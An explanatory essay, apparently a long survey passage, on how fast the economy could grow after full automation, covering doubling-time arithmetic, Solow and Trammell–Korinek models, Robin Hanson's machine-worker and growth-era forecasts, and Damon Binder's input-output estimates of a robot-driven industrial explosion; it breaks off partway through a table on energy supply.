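# Economic growth after full automation: how fast the economy could double and what happens to human incomes

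## Growth rates, doubling times and why labour limits growth today

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. For two centuries it has come mostly from better technology and more machines per worker, but making, moving or selling almost anything has still required some human labour. Full automation means that machines can do every job, or nearly every job, at a cost that competes with human workers. Economists want to know how fast output would then grow, and what people would earn in an economy that no longer needed their work.

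Arguments about full automation often conflate three claims: that machines can do all work, that they do it more cheaply than people, and that firms have switched to them. If a robot cleans a hotel room as well as a cleaner but costs ten times the cleaner's wage, only the first claim is true of it. If its cost falls to half the wage, the second is true as well, but hotels may still take years to buy it. Full automation, as used here, requires only the first two. Most growth models assume that firms use the cheapest input at once, so they describe an economy in which firms have also switched. Their doubling times therefore apply to the economy after the change and do not predict when the change will happen or how long it will take.

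Economists have debated how machines affect workers since at least the early nineteenth century. In a chapter added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machines benefit every class and argued that they could harm workers. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 of "technological unemployment", and expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century, or 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) dates the modern discussion to Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that artificial intelligence would soon be able to replace all human labour. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which tractors partly and then completely replaced in farming.

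### Doubling times

Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. If an economy grows continuously at a steady annual rate, its doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate. At 2 per cent, that is 0.693 / 0.02, or about 35 years.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time, continuous rate | Doubling time, compounded once a year | Output after ten years, compounded once a year |
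|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.7 years | 35.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 23.1 years | 23.4 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 8.3 months | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The two middle columns are nearly equal at today's growth rates but differ considerably at high ones. A continuous rate applies at every moment, so the output added in January is itself growing by February. A rate of 45 per cent applied once, at the end of the year, multiplies output by 1.45. Split into two half-yearly steps of 22.5 per cent, it multiplies output by 1.50, and in twelve monthly steps by 1.56. As the steps get shorter, the multiple approaches e^0.45, or about 1.57. A continuous rate of 45 per cent therefore equals growth of about 57 per cent a year, with a doubling time of about eighteen months. Reading the 45 per cent as an ordinary annual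 rate gives a doubling time of more than twenty-two months. Papers on automation use both conventions and don't always label which one applies.

Writers on AI usually keep the term "explosive growth" for 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the present rate.

### The long record

World output grew from 79 trillion international dollars in 2000 to about 180 trillion in 2025, at 2021 prices, according to the World Bank. (An international dollar buys what one US dollar would buy in the United States, so the unit corrects for differences in living costs.) Growth averaged 3.4 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 21 years. Output per person grew by about 2.2 per cent a year, and population growth accounted for the rest. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to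 The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The standard source for earlier centuries is the collection that the economic historian Angus Maddison began and that Bolt and van Zanden (2024) extended to 169 countries in *Maddison Project Database 2023*. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines it with World Bank data to cover the years 1 to 2025. Rough doubling times can be calculated from Maddison's own summary in the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*. In the first millennium, population grew by a sixth and income per person did not grow, so output would have taken about 4,500 years to double. From 1000 to 1820, population grew fourfold and income per person rose by half, so output rose about sixfold, doubling roughly every 320 years. From 1820 to 1998, output rose nearly fiftyfold, doubling about every 32 years. Growth in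 that period was fastest in the half-century after 1950, at 3.9 per cent a year by the OECD's count, or a doubling in 18 years. Output per person rose by 1,271 per cent, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), but this was only 1.3 per cent a year.

Population is almost the only evidence of economic growth in prehistory. DeLong (1998) uses the economist Michael Kremer's estimates of perhaps 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings in 990,000 years.

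The recent figures are reliable enough, but the older ones are much less certain. Bolt and van Zanden grade historical estimates from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (a range of proxies), and they give no region better than a 3 for 1820. They call the figures for sub-Saharan Africa before 1950, except South Africa's, highly speculative. A doubling time of 320 years could easily be 250 or 400. But errors of that size are far too small to explain the change in doubling times from centuries to decades. The economist Robin Hanson later extrapolated this change to a possible next era.

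### Two regularities of the industrial era

Economies at the technological frontier have followed steady patterns over the last two centuries. Nicholas Kaldor pointed this out in 1957 and 1961, and two of his "stylized facts" matter most here. The first is that output per person grows at a roughly constant long-run rate, about 2 per cent a year. The second is that the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, stays roughly constant, at about 60 per cent in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which means everything produced or owned that yields income or helps production, such as machines, buildings, computers, shares and patents.

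Kaldor's 1961 paper contains no data. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) tested its claims on American and British figures since the Second World War. The claims mostly hold as flat trends, with large swings around them. But growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the American labour share has fallen since 1990. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s, then recovered to its old average of two thirds.

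So these regularities loosely describe a particular period. Trammell and Korinek note that the world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution and might rise again. To judge whether automation could raise it, we need to know why growth has been so steady, which growth theory explains by the scarcity of labour.

### What an extra machine adds

Economists describe production with a function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. They normally assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Doubling only the machines normally raises output by less than that.

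A hypothetical workshop with 10 workers and 10 machines makes 10 units of output a year. Its output is the cube root of K × L × L, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers, a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. An eleventh machine adds about 0.32 units. If the workshop already has 80 machines, one more adds only 0.08 because the same ten people have to run them all, an effect called diminishing returns. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, which sets that input's pay in a competitive market. A firm that offers a worker less will lose the worker to a rival, and a firm that has to pay more than the worker adds will cut the job. With 10 workers and 10 machines, one more worker adds about two thirds of a unit and one more machine about one third. The workers then earn 6.7 of the 10 units produced and the machines' owners earn the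 other 3.3, so the labour share is two thirds.

How quickly returns diminish depends on how easily machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when workers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. Machines and workers are complements if the elasticity is below one, meaning that the scarcer input limits output, and substitutes if it is above one. The cube-root formula has an elasticity of one. The table shows the same workshop's output at four elasticities. The workshop always has ten workers, and each case starts from 10 units of output and a labour share of two thirds.

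| Elasticity of substitution | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines | 80 machines | Labour share with 80 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 10 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 13.0 | 17.8 | 25.9 | 41% |
| Infinite (two machines do one worker's job) | 10 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 20% |

In the top row, output can never exceed 15 units, however many machines the owner buys, and nearly all income goes to the workers, who are the bottleneck. In the bottom row, returns do not diminish, so the eightieth machine adds as much output as the eleventh. The workers' share of income shrinks as the owner buys more machines.

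Based on published estimates, Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity at one or lower in today's economy. They point out that it may depend on how abundant each input is, and may change over time for other reasons. Much of the debate about growth after automation is about what happens to this parameter.

### Why machines alone stop raising output

Most economists still start from Robert Solow's 1956 model. It combines the production function with a rule for how capital builds up. Each year, people invest a fixed fraction of output in new machines, and a fixed fraction of the old machines wears out.

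Suppose the workshop is the whole economy. One unit of output can become one new machine, people invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The elasticity is one and the workforce stays at ten. With 10 machines, output is 10, so people build 2 machines in a year while half a machine wears out. The stock of machines rises by 15 per cent and output by 4.8 per cent. This rapid growth slows to 2.5 per cent a year at 20 machines and 1 per cent at 40. At 80 machines, output is 20 and growth stops, because the 4 machines people build each year only replace the 4 that wear out.

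Growth stops because wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output, and with it investment, rises more slowly, since each extra machine adds less than the one before. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. Investing a larger share of output delays this but doesn't prevent it. If people invested 40 per cent of output instead of 20, the stock would climb to about 226 machines and output would rise by 41 per cent to 28 units, and then both would stop growing.

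Better technology keeps growth going. Suppose that methods improve so that each worker gets 2 per cent more done every year, which economists call labour-augmenting technology. Ten workers can then do the work of 10.2 next year and of more than 12 after ten years, so the effective workforce grows even if the number of workers does not. The economy settles on a path where output, machines and wages all grow at 2 per cent. Capital on that path is worth 2.9 years of output, earns a gross return of about 12 per cent a year, and takes a constant third of income. These are round numbers chosen for convenience, but they are close to the American data. Herrendorf and colleagues fit flat trends to the postwar figures at 2.9 years of output, a return of 11 per cent and, for the corporate sector, a labour share of 68 per cent. The model reproduces both of Kaldor's regularities, but it takes the 2 per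 cent as given and does not explain it. Trammell and Korinek describe the causes of technological progress as still highly uncertain.

A technology's effect on growth depends on which input it improves. Doubling a machine's speed has the same effect on output as adding a second machine, so it meets the same diminishing returns. If the elasticity is below one, as in the top row of the table, better machines push output towards a ceiling set by the supply of labour. An AI that only made existing equipment more productive would then have modest effects on growth and would raise the labour share towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Korinek note that this is the reverse of what most people expect from AI and of what has happened in the most automated industries. If the elasticity is above one, adding machines could sustain growth without technical progress, but the labour share would then have drifted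 towards zero over the industrial era. It has instead stayed steady, which is a reason to think that machines have so far been poor replacements for people.

Machines need not remain poor replacements for workers, and ordinary growth makes replacement more attractive by raising wages. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek model an economy where a robot able to do any worker's job is possible from the start, but nobody builds it at first because it costs too much. If one robot takes 100 units of capital and labour earns two thirds of income, those 100 units earn more as ordinary equipment than the robot could earn at a worker's wage until the economy has 50 units of capital per worker. Beyond that point, firms build robots. If capital per worker starts at 25 units and grows at 2 per cent a year, it reaches 50 in 35 years, even if the robot never becomes cheaper or better.

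## The case for doubling every year or two: machine workers in standard growth models

Once a robot can do any job for less than the wage, people can enlarge the workforce by investing in robots. Trammell and Korinek start with the simplest case, where machines replace workers perfectly. Yearly output is then Y = A × K + B × L, where each of the K machines adds A and each of the L workers adds B. As machines multiply, the workers' contribution becomes a negligible part of output, and output becomes proportional to capital.

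Growth can then continue without better technology. The growth rate is the share of output invested times A, minus the rate at which machines wear out. In the workshop where two machines do one worker's job and each machine adds a third of a unit a year, the ten workers hardly matter once there are 300 machines. The machines make 100 units a year, people turn 20 into new machines, and 15 old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 1.7 per cent a year. It keeps growing, whereas the Cobb-Douglas workshop stopped at 80 machines.

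But 1.7 per cent is slower than growth today. If each machine added a full unit a year, the rate would be 15 per cent. If people also invested half of output, it would be 45 per cent, and the economy would double in about eighteen months. Full automation stops labour from limiting growth, but the growth rate still depends on how much a machine produces relative to its cost and how much people invest.

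Better technology raises A, which raises the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. So automating production is enough to make growth accelerate, even if people still do all the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar result from a model that splits production into physical work and information processing. In that model, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing power and robots if automation is full, but still depends on making people more productive at the tasks machines can't do if automation is partial.

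### Land and the multiplier on technology

Production needs natural resources in fixed supply, which economists call "land", and these bring back diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek assume that land has an elasticity of substitution of one with everything else, so it keeps a constant share of income. They set that share at 5 per cent, slightly more than natural resources earn now. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 93 per cent instead of 100. That small shortfall stops growth from accelerating indefinitely, and the economy settles at a steady growth rate equal to the growth rate of technology times a multiplier.

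The multiplier comes from reinvestment. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1 per cent, and in time the capital stock also grows by 1 per cent. Since capital earns 95 per cent of income, the extra capital raises output by another 0.95 per cent. This pays for more capital, which adds 0.90 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20 per cent. Today capital earns about a third of income, so the gains shrink quickly (1, 0.33, 0.11) and add up to only 1.5 per cent.

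| Share of income earned by fixed factors | Multiplier | Growth if technology improves 1% a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (labour today, with a constant population) | 1.5 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 14 years |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 6.9 years |
| 5% | 20 | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 2% | 50 | 50% | 1.4 years |

The result is very sensitive to the future resource share, which nobody can measure in advance. Today's share comes from an economy that grows at about 3 per cent a year, and it could rise in one that doubles every few years. If the elasticity is below one, land's share will climb towards 100 per cent and growth will eventually stall.

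Trammell and Korinek doubt that this would happen soon. The resource share is not rising appreciably, low concentrations of rare-earth metals are common in the Earth's crust, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose in step with output, it would match all that sunlight after a little more than twelve doublings, or about 43 years at 3.5 years each.

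The economy can also take a long time to reach its steady rate. Suppose capital starts at 2.9 years of output, as in the United States, 5 per cent of it wears out each year, and people keep investing 20 per cent of output. If automation doesn't make capital more productive, growth starts at about 3 per cent and is still just under 10 per cent after a century. If people invested 60 per cent of output, growth would start at about 16 per cent. So even with a land share of 5 per cent, output would double every 3.5 years soon after automation only if people invested far more, or if machines produced much more per dollar than today's capital does.

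### Hanson's model

Computers are a kind of capital that produces much more per dollar every year. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper first drafted in 1998, made them the machines that replace workers. The production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how much each input matters, so 1 per cent more labour raises output by α per cent. Ordinary computers complement workers. Hanson adds machines that replace workers by writing labour as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machine workers. Machine workers and ordinary computers have the same price, P, which falls steadily.

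Investors put their money wherever it earns most, until every kind of capital earns the same return. A computer has to earn more than a building of the same price, because it loses value as newer computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is constant and computer prices fall steadily, the amount a computer must earn each year falls at the same rate as its price. At first a machine worker would earn less than this, so nobody builds one. As wages rise and computer prices fall, machine workers eventually become profitable. From then on investors build as many as they can profitably employ, and wages fall with the price of computers.

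The steady growth rate, g, depends on the growth rates of general technology (a) and the human population (h) and on the rate at which computer prices fall (p). Before machines replace workers it is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards it is

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

With machine workers, labour becomes an input that people can buy with extra output, instead of one that grows at its own pace. This shrinks the multiplier's denominator and so makes the multiplier larger. Falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too.

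Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growth of 1.5 per cent a year and technology growth of 1 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. Before the change, growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. After it, growth is (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months.

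The table divides the two growth rates by source. Each entry is an input's exponent times that input's growth rate.

| Source of growth | Before (percentage points) | After (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Labour | 0.38 | 19.9 |
| Other capital | 2.15 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary computers | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.31 | 45.0 |

Labour contributes so much because the number of machine workers grows at a continuous rate of about 80 per cent a year, which multiplies it by 2.2 annually. This is the sum of two continuous rates, because spending on machine workers rises at 45 per cent a year while their price falls at 35 per cent. Other capital grows as fast as the output that pays for it.

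### How much depends on falling computer prices

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. The missing 0.23 acts like a fixed factor that earns 23 per cent of income, far more than Trammell and Korinek's 5 per cent. Hanson chose this deliberately to keep the estimate low, but his model still produces faster growth than theirs because computer prices keep falling. If prices stopped falling when machines took over, the equation would give 1 / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same growth rate as before. About 41 of the model's 45 percentage points of growth come from the assumption that the cost of a machine worker halves every two years, indefinitely.

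The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Hanson worked out the first four rows, and the last three apply the same equation to different inputs.

| Case | Growth rate (continuous) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all human jobs | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all of them | 45% | 18 months |
| Human-only services keep a share of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| All three exponents are 20% higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
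| Computers improve at the recent rate for AI chips | 51% | 16 months |
| Half of labour's share goes to robots whose cost does not fall | 26% | 2.6 years |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

Human-only services are those that buyers value because a person provides them. Hanson's example is the status of having a real person serve you. These services slow growth only moderately in the model, because everything else can still expand.

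Recent figures for AI chips support Hanson's guess about prices. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which halves the cost of a computation every 21 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that growth rate is 36 to 66 per cent. In Hanson's equation, the economy would then double every 13 to 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance.

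Machine workers need more than chips, however. A bricklaying robot also needs motors, joints and a battery, and the model doesn't allow for these parts falling in price more slowly than processors. The table therefore includes robots whose cost stays constant. If these robots took over half of labour's share, growth would still be 26 per cent.

The model also lets people buy any number of computers without pushing up the price. That has not been true in 2026. The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026) tracked 18 popular memory and storage products and found price rises of 85 to 553 per cent, as manufacturers moved capacity to AI customers. Ferreira's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026) reports that makers of AI servers have raised prices by up to 45 per cent months after signing contracts. Shortages like these usually end when new factories open, so they are weak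 evidence about the trend over decades. But they show that prices can rise sharply when demand grows faster than factories can supply, and in Hanson's model the number of machine workers more than doubles every year.

### Which assumptions are cautious

Hanson holds the growth rate of technology constant even when the economy grows ten times faster, although a larger economy would presumably do more research and gain more experience. In one variant, technology instead improves with everything the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the number ever built, a process economists call learning by doing. Hanson sets the strength of both effects so that the economy again doubles every 16 years before machines replace workers. If machines then take over work worth 0.9 per cent of output, so that labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months,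 compared with 14 years under constant technology growth. If the exponent falls to 0.24, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

The model starts so close to the threshold between ordinary and explosive growth that one percentage point of automation can move it from one to the other, which makes it too fragile to forecast with. Hanson treats it as an illustration and relies on the version with constant technology growth.

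Other assumptions, by contrast, are optimistic. Capital never wears out in the model, and people can build it instantly and use it at once. Neither assumption affects the steady growth rate of 45 per cent, because wear and construction delays reduce the amount of capital that the economy holds, and the rate doesn't depend on that amount. They do affect how quickly the economy could reach that rate.

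Growth this fast also depends on how much people save. In another essay from 1998, Hanson assumes that investors want a return of about 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. At 45 per cent growth, that means an interest rate of around 47 per cent, and people would have to invest about three quarters of output (counting education as investment), compared with two fifths before the change. People might well save that much at such returns, especially if most income went to owners of capital, but the model assumes that they would.

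In the simple model, machines also become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson built another version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Machines start with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage, then move on to those where the advantage is larger. The growth equation is almost the same, except that labour's share shrinks gradually.

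The switch from people to machines could still be quick. Suppose that people's advantage over machines is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. At 2 per cent growth, it would take about six years. Modelling hardware, software and education separately changes little. But all these versions assume an elasticity of substitution of one between jobs. With a lower elasticity, the jobs that people still do would hold back output much more.

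Both this model and Trammell and Korinek's treat output as a single good, but real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many goods, weighted by spending on each. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, points out that once new goods appear, this average can fall even while productive capacity grows faster and faster. If an economy doubled its capacity every eighteen months, its measured GDP might not grow by 57 per cent a year.

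### The argument from past growth eras

Hanson also argued from history, without a model of machines, that growth could become very fast. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures from genetics, and described the series as a few eras, each with a constant doubling time. Hanson's preferred version in 2000 has three eras.

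| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times (over the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next era speeds growth up by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson also fitted a simpler version, which adds the eras together and requires an extra one between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Its estimates for the next doubling time are roughly three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. So the forecast depends largely on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one change or two. In the final version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new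 era within a century, with a doubling time of days.

We can't tell from the pattern what will cause the next change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that machine workers could, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while mining, energy, farming and transport each make up a small part of the economy. Even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of American output. Only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour would affect enough of the economy. People can also build a machine worker much faster than they can raise and educate a child, and Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth rates.

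Two or three transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the data for the earliest era consist of a handful of population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits the same history with a single curve. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations along the curve. The curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, which Roodman doesn't take literally. Hanson had tried a simpler accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and fitted much worse than separate eras, with an average error of 10 per cent instead of under 2.

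Hanson tested the eras by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the start of industrial dominance at 2060 instead of 2020. It still got nearly the same doubling time for the industrial era. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth speeds better than dates.

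Growth since then has been slower than the model implies. In the preferred version, the farming and industrial parts of the economy are equally large in 2020, so growth that year should have been about 5.5 per cent, halfway between their two rates. Measured world growth has averaged 3.4 per cent since 2000.

### The forecast for 2025

Hanson's paper on machine intelligence cited a median prediction, from the work on eras, that the economy would shift to doubling every one to two years around 2025. Instead, the world economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, a rate that doubles output in about 20 years. Nor do many people expect the shift soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was for American growth of about 2.5 per cent a year by 2030.

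A median leaves half the probability for later dates, so one missed year doesn't refute the forecast. The predicted dates have also kept changing, which is more telling. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a shift within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. The IEEE Spectrum article called the change either "overdue" or due by around 2075, depending on the earlier era used for comparison. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) put it sometime in the next century, and a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* put it "in the next few centuries". Such forecasts are hard to test, and a reader of Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction and thought the 45 per cent figure much bolder.

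Four days before the *Long-Run Growth Trends* announcement, Hanson (1998) had given a very different date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, putting the start of very fast growth at around 2150. Hanson based this date on saving rather than past eras, using growth rates to infer how much of their capital people had devoted to making more capital, relative to the share of the returns that investors keep. The figure was 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995, and a straight line through these points reaches 100 per cent in about 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the line was drawn through only three points. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was weak, did not expect better data to support it, and mentioned the new work on growth eras instead.

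Hanson used two methods in the same year and got dates 125 years apart. Neither method uses any information about what machines can do. The essay's argument about bottlenecks is more convincing than its date. Production needs land, energy, skilled people and legal decisions, among other things, so a technology that improves only one of them is soon limited by the others. To speed up the whole economy, Hanson wrote, a technology must raise the return on even the worst investment, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do that quickly. Machines that could do every job would come closer than any earlier technology, but they would still need land, energy and permission to build.

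## The case from industry: how fast machines and factories could copy themselves

The growth models above treat every machine, building and power line as one kind of capital, and their results depend on numbers the modellers chose. But governments publish detailed records of what factories buy and own. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder used the American records to calculate how fast factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots and computers did all the work. He estimates that output could double about once a year, even if technology stopped improving.

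### What an input-output table records

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for steel and cars, for example, is the value of the steel used to make a dollar's worth of cars. Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), he used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

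These purchases cover only what production uses up. A steel mill also needs furnaces and buildings that last for years, so Binder adds two more tables. One gives the equipment and buildings each industry holds per dollar of yearly output, and the other gives how much of them wears out and must be replaced each year. Together, the tables determine the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

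Suppose an economy has two industries, steel mills and machine works, and needs no workers. A machine in a mill makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine works makes one new machine a year from 2 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy has 150 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in the mills and 100 in the machine works.

| | Steel mills | Machine works | Total |
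|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Output per year | 200 tonnes of steel | 100 machines | |
| Steel used per year | 0 | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Machines worn out per year | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Of the 100 new machines, 15 replace worn-out ones and 85 are additions, so the stock grows at a rate of 57 per cent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the economy doubles every 1.2 years. Any other split would slow growth, because either steel would pile up unused or machines would stand idle for lack of it.

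With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output, A is the table of purchases, D the table of replacements, B the table of equipment and buildings, and g the growth rate. The equation divides each industry's output among goods that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital, leaving nothing for people to consume. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, and only one mix of industries achieves it.

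### The result for the United States

Binder's model uses 398 industries from the latest detailed American tables, which describe 2017. It includes about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings and $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities. Two new industries, robots and computing, replace all human labour in the model. Every other industry keeps its 2017 methods, and the economy doesn't trade with the rest of the world.

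The result depends heavily on how many hours a week machines work. Construction equipment now works about 40 hours and mines about 46. In the table below, "emergency use" means every plant runs day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. "Round the clock" means no machine ever stops, a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Each row adds one more limit to those above it.

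| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time, current use | Doubling time, emergency use | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 85% | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 79% | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 70% | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
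| Construction and delivery take time | 59% | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of output | 32% | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

If all output is reinvested, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in 9 months with round-the-clock use. If part of output is consumed, doubling takes 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years with round-the-clock use. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 59 per cent raises output by about 80 per cent in a year.

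In such an economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of output today to 17 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, while robots would make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. The result therefore depends on automating factories, building sites, mines and power stations, and hardly at all on automating work such as law or babysitting. Binder also argues that growth would continue even if a few tasks still needed people, although this depends on how essential those tasks are.

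### What robots and computing would cost

A humanoid robot needs much the same materials and parts as a car, including metal, motors and electronics. Binder puts today's price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and assumes that mass production would bring it down to $30,000. At that price, a robot that worked almost without a break and did as much per hour as a person paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, Binder notes, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But these prices are for robot bodies, and no robot on sale can yet do the whole job of a bricklayer or an electrician.

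The computing estimate is shakier. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and performs about 30 million billion operations a second. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. By that estimate, one server matches about 30 brains. Since it can run all 8,760 hours of the year and people work only about 2,000, it could replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range for matching a brain spans a factor of ten thousand.

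Binder tested these assumptions by making both robots and computing ten times as expensive. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this cuts the growth rate at emergency use from 79 to 46 per cent and raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, although Binder says in the essay that it wouldn't affect growth significantly. Growth is still very fast, but the test covers only a small part of the uncertainty about computing. Replying to a reader, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a great deal, but expected those costs to fall quickly.

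### Ore, oil and electricity

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig deeper and process more rock. Among the common metals, this matters most for copper. The average ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so Binder assumes that doubling the economy would take about as much again, or 800 million tonnes. The ore would then be 0.37 per cent copper, and miners would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. In an economy ten times as large, they would need 3.3 times as much, and the ore would be close to 0.1 per cent copper. Below that level, copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes perhaps a hundred to a thousand times more energy to extract.

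The supply of metals would hardly slow growth. Steel is the most important metal in a rapidly growing economy, and iron ore is plentiful. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that having to mine poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by about 2 percentage points.

Oil is a much tighter limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's capital took about 500 billion. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that people burn in the meantime. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times as large as today. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

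The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources, which takes more capital per unit of energy.

| Energy supply (emergency use, before construction delays) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 79% | 11 months |
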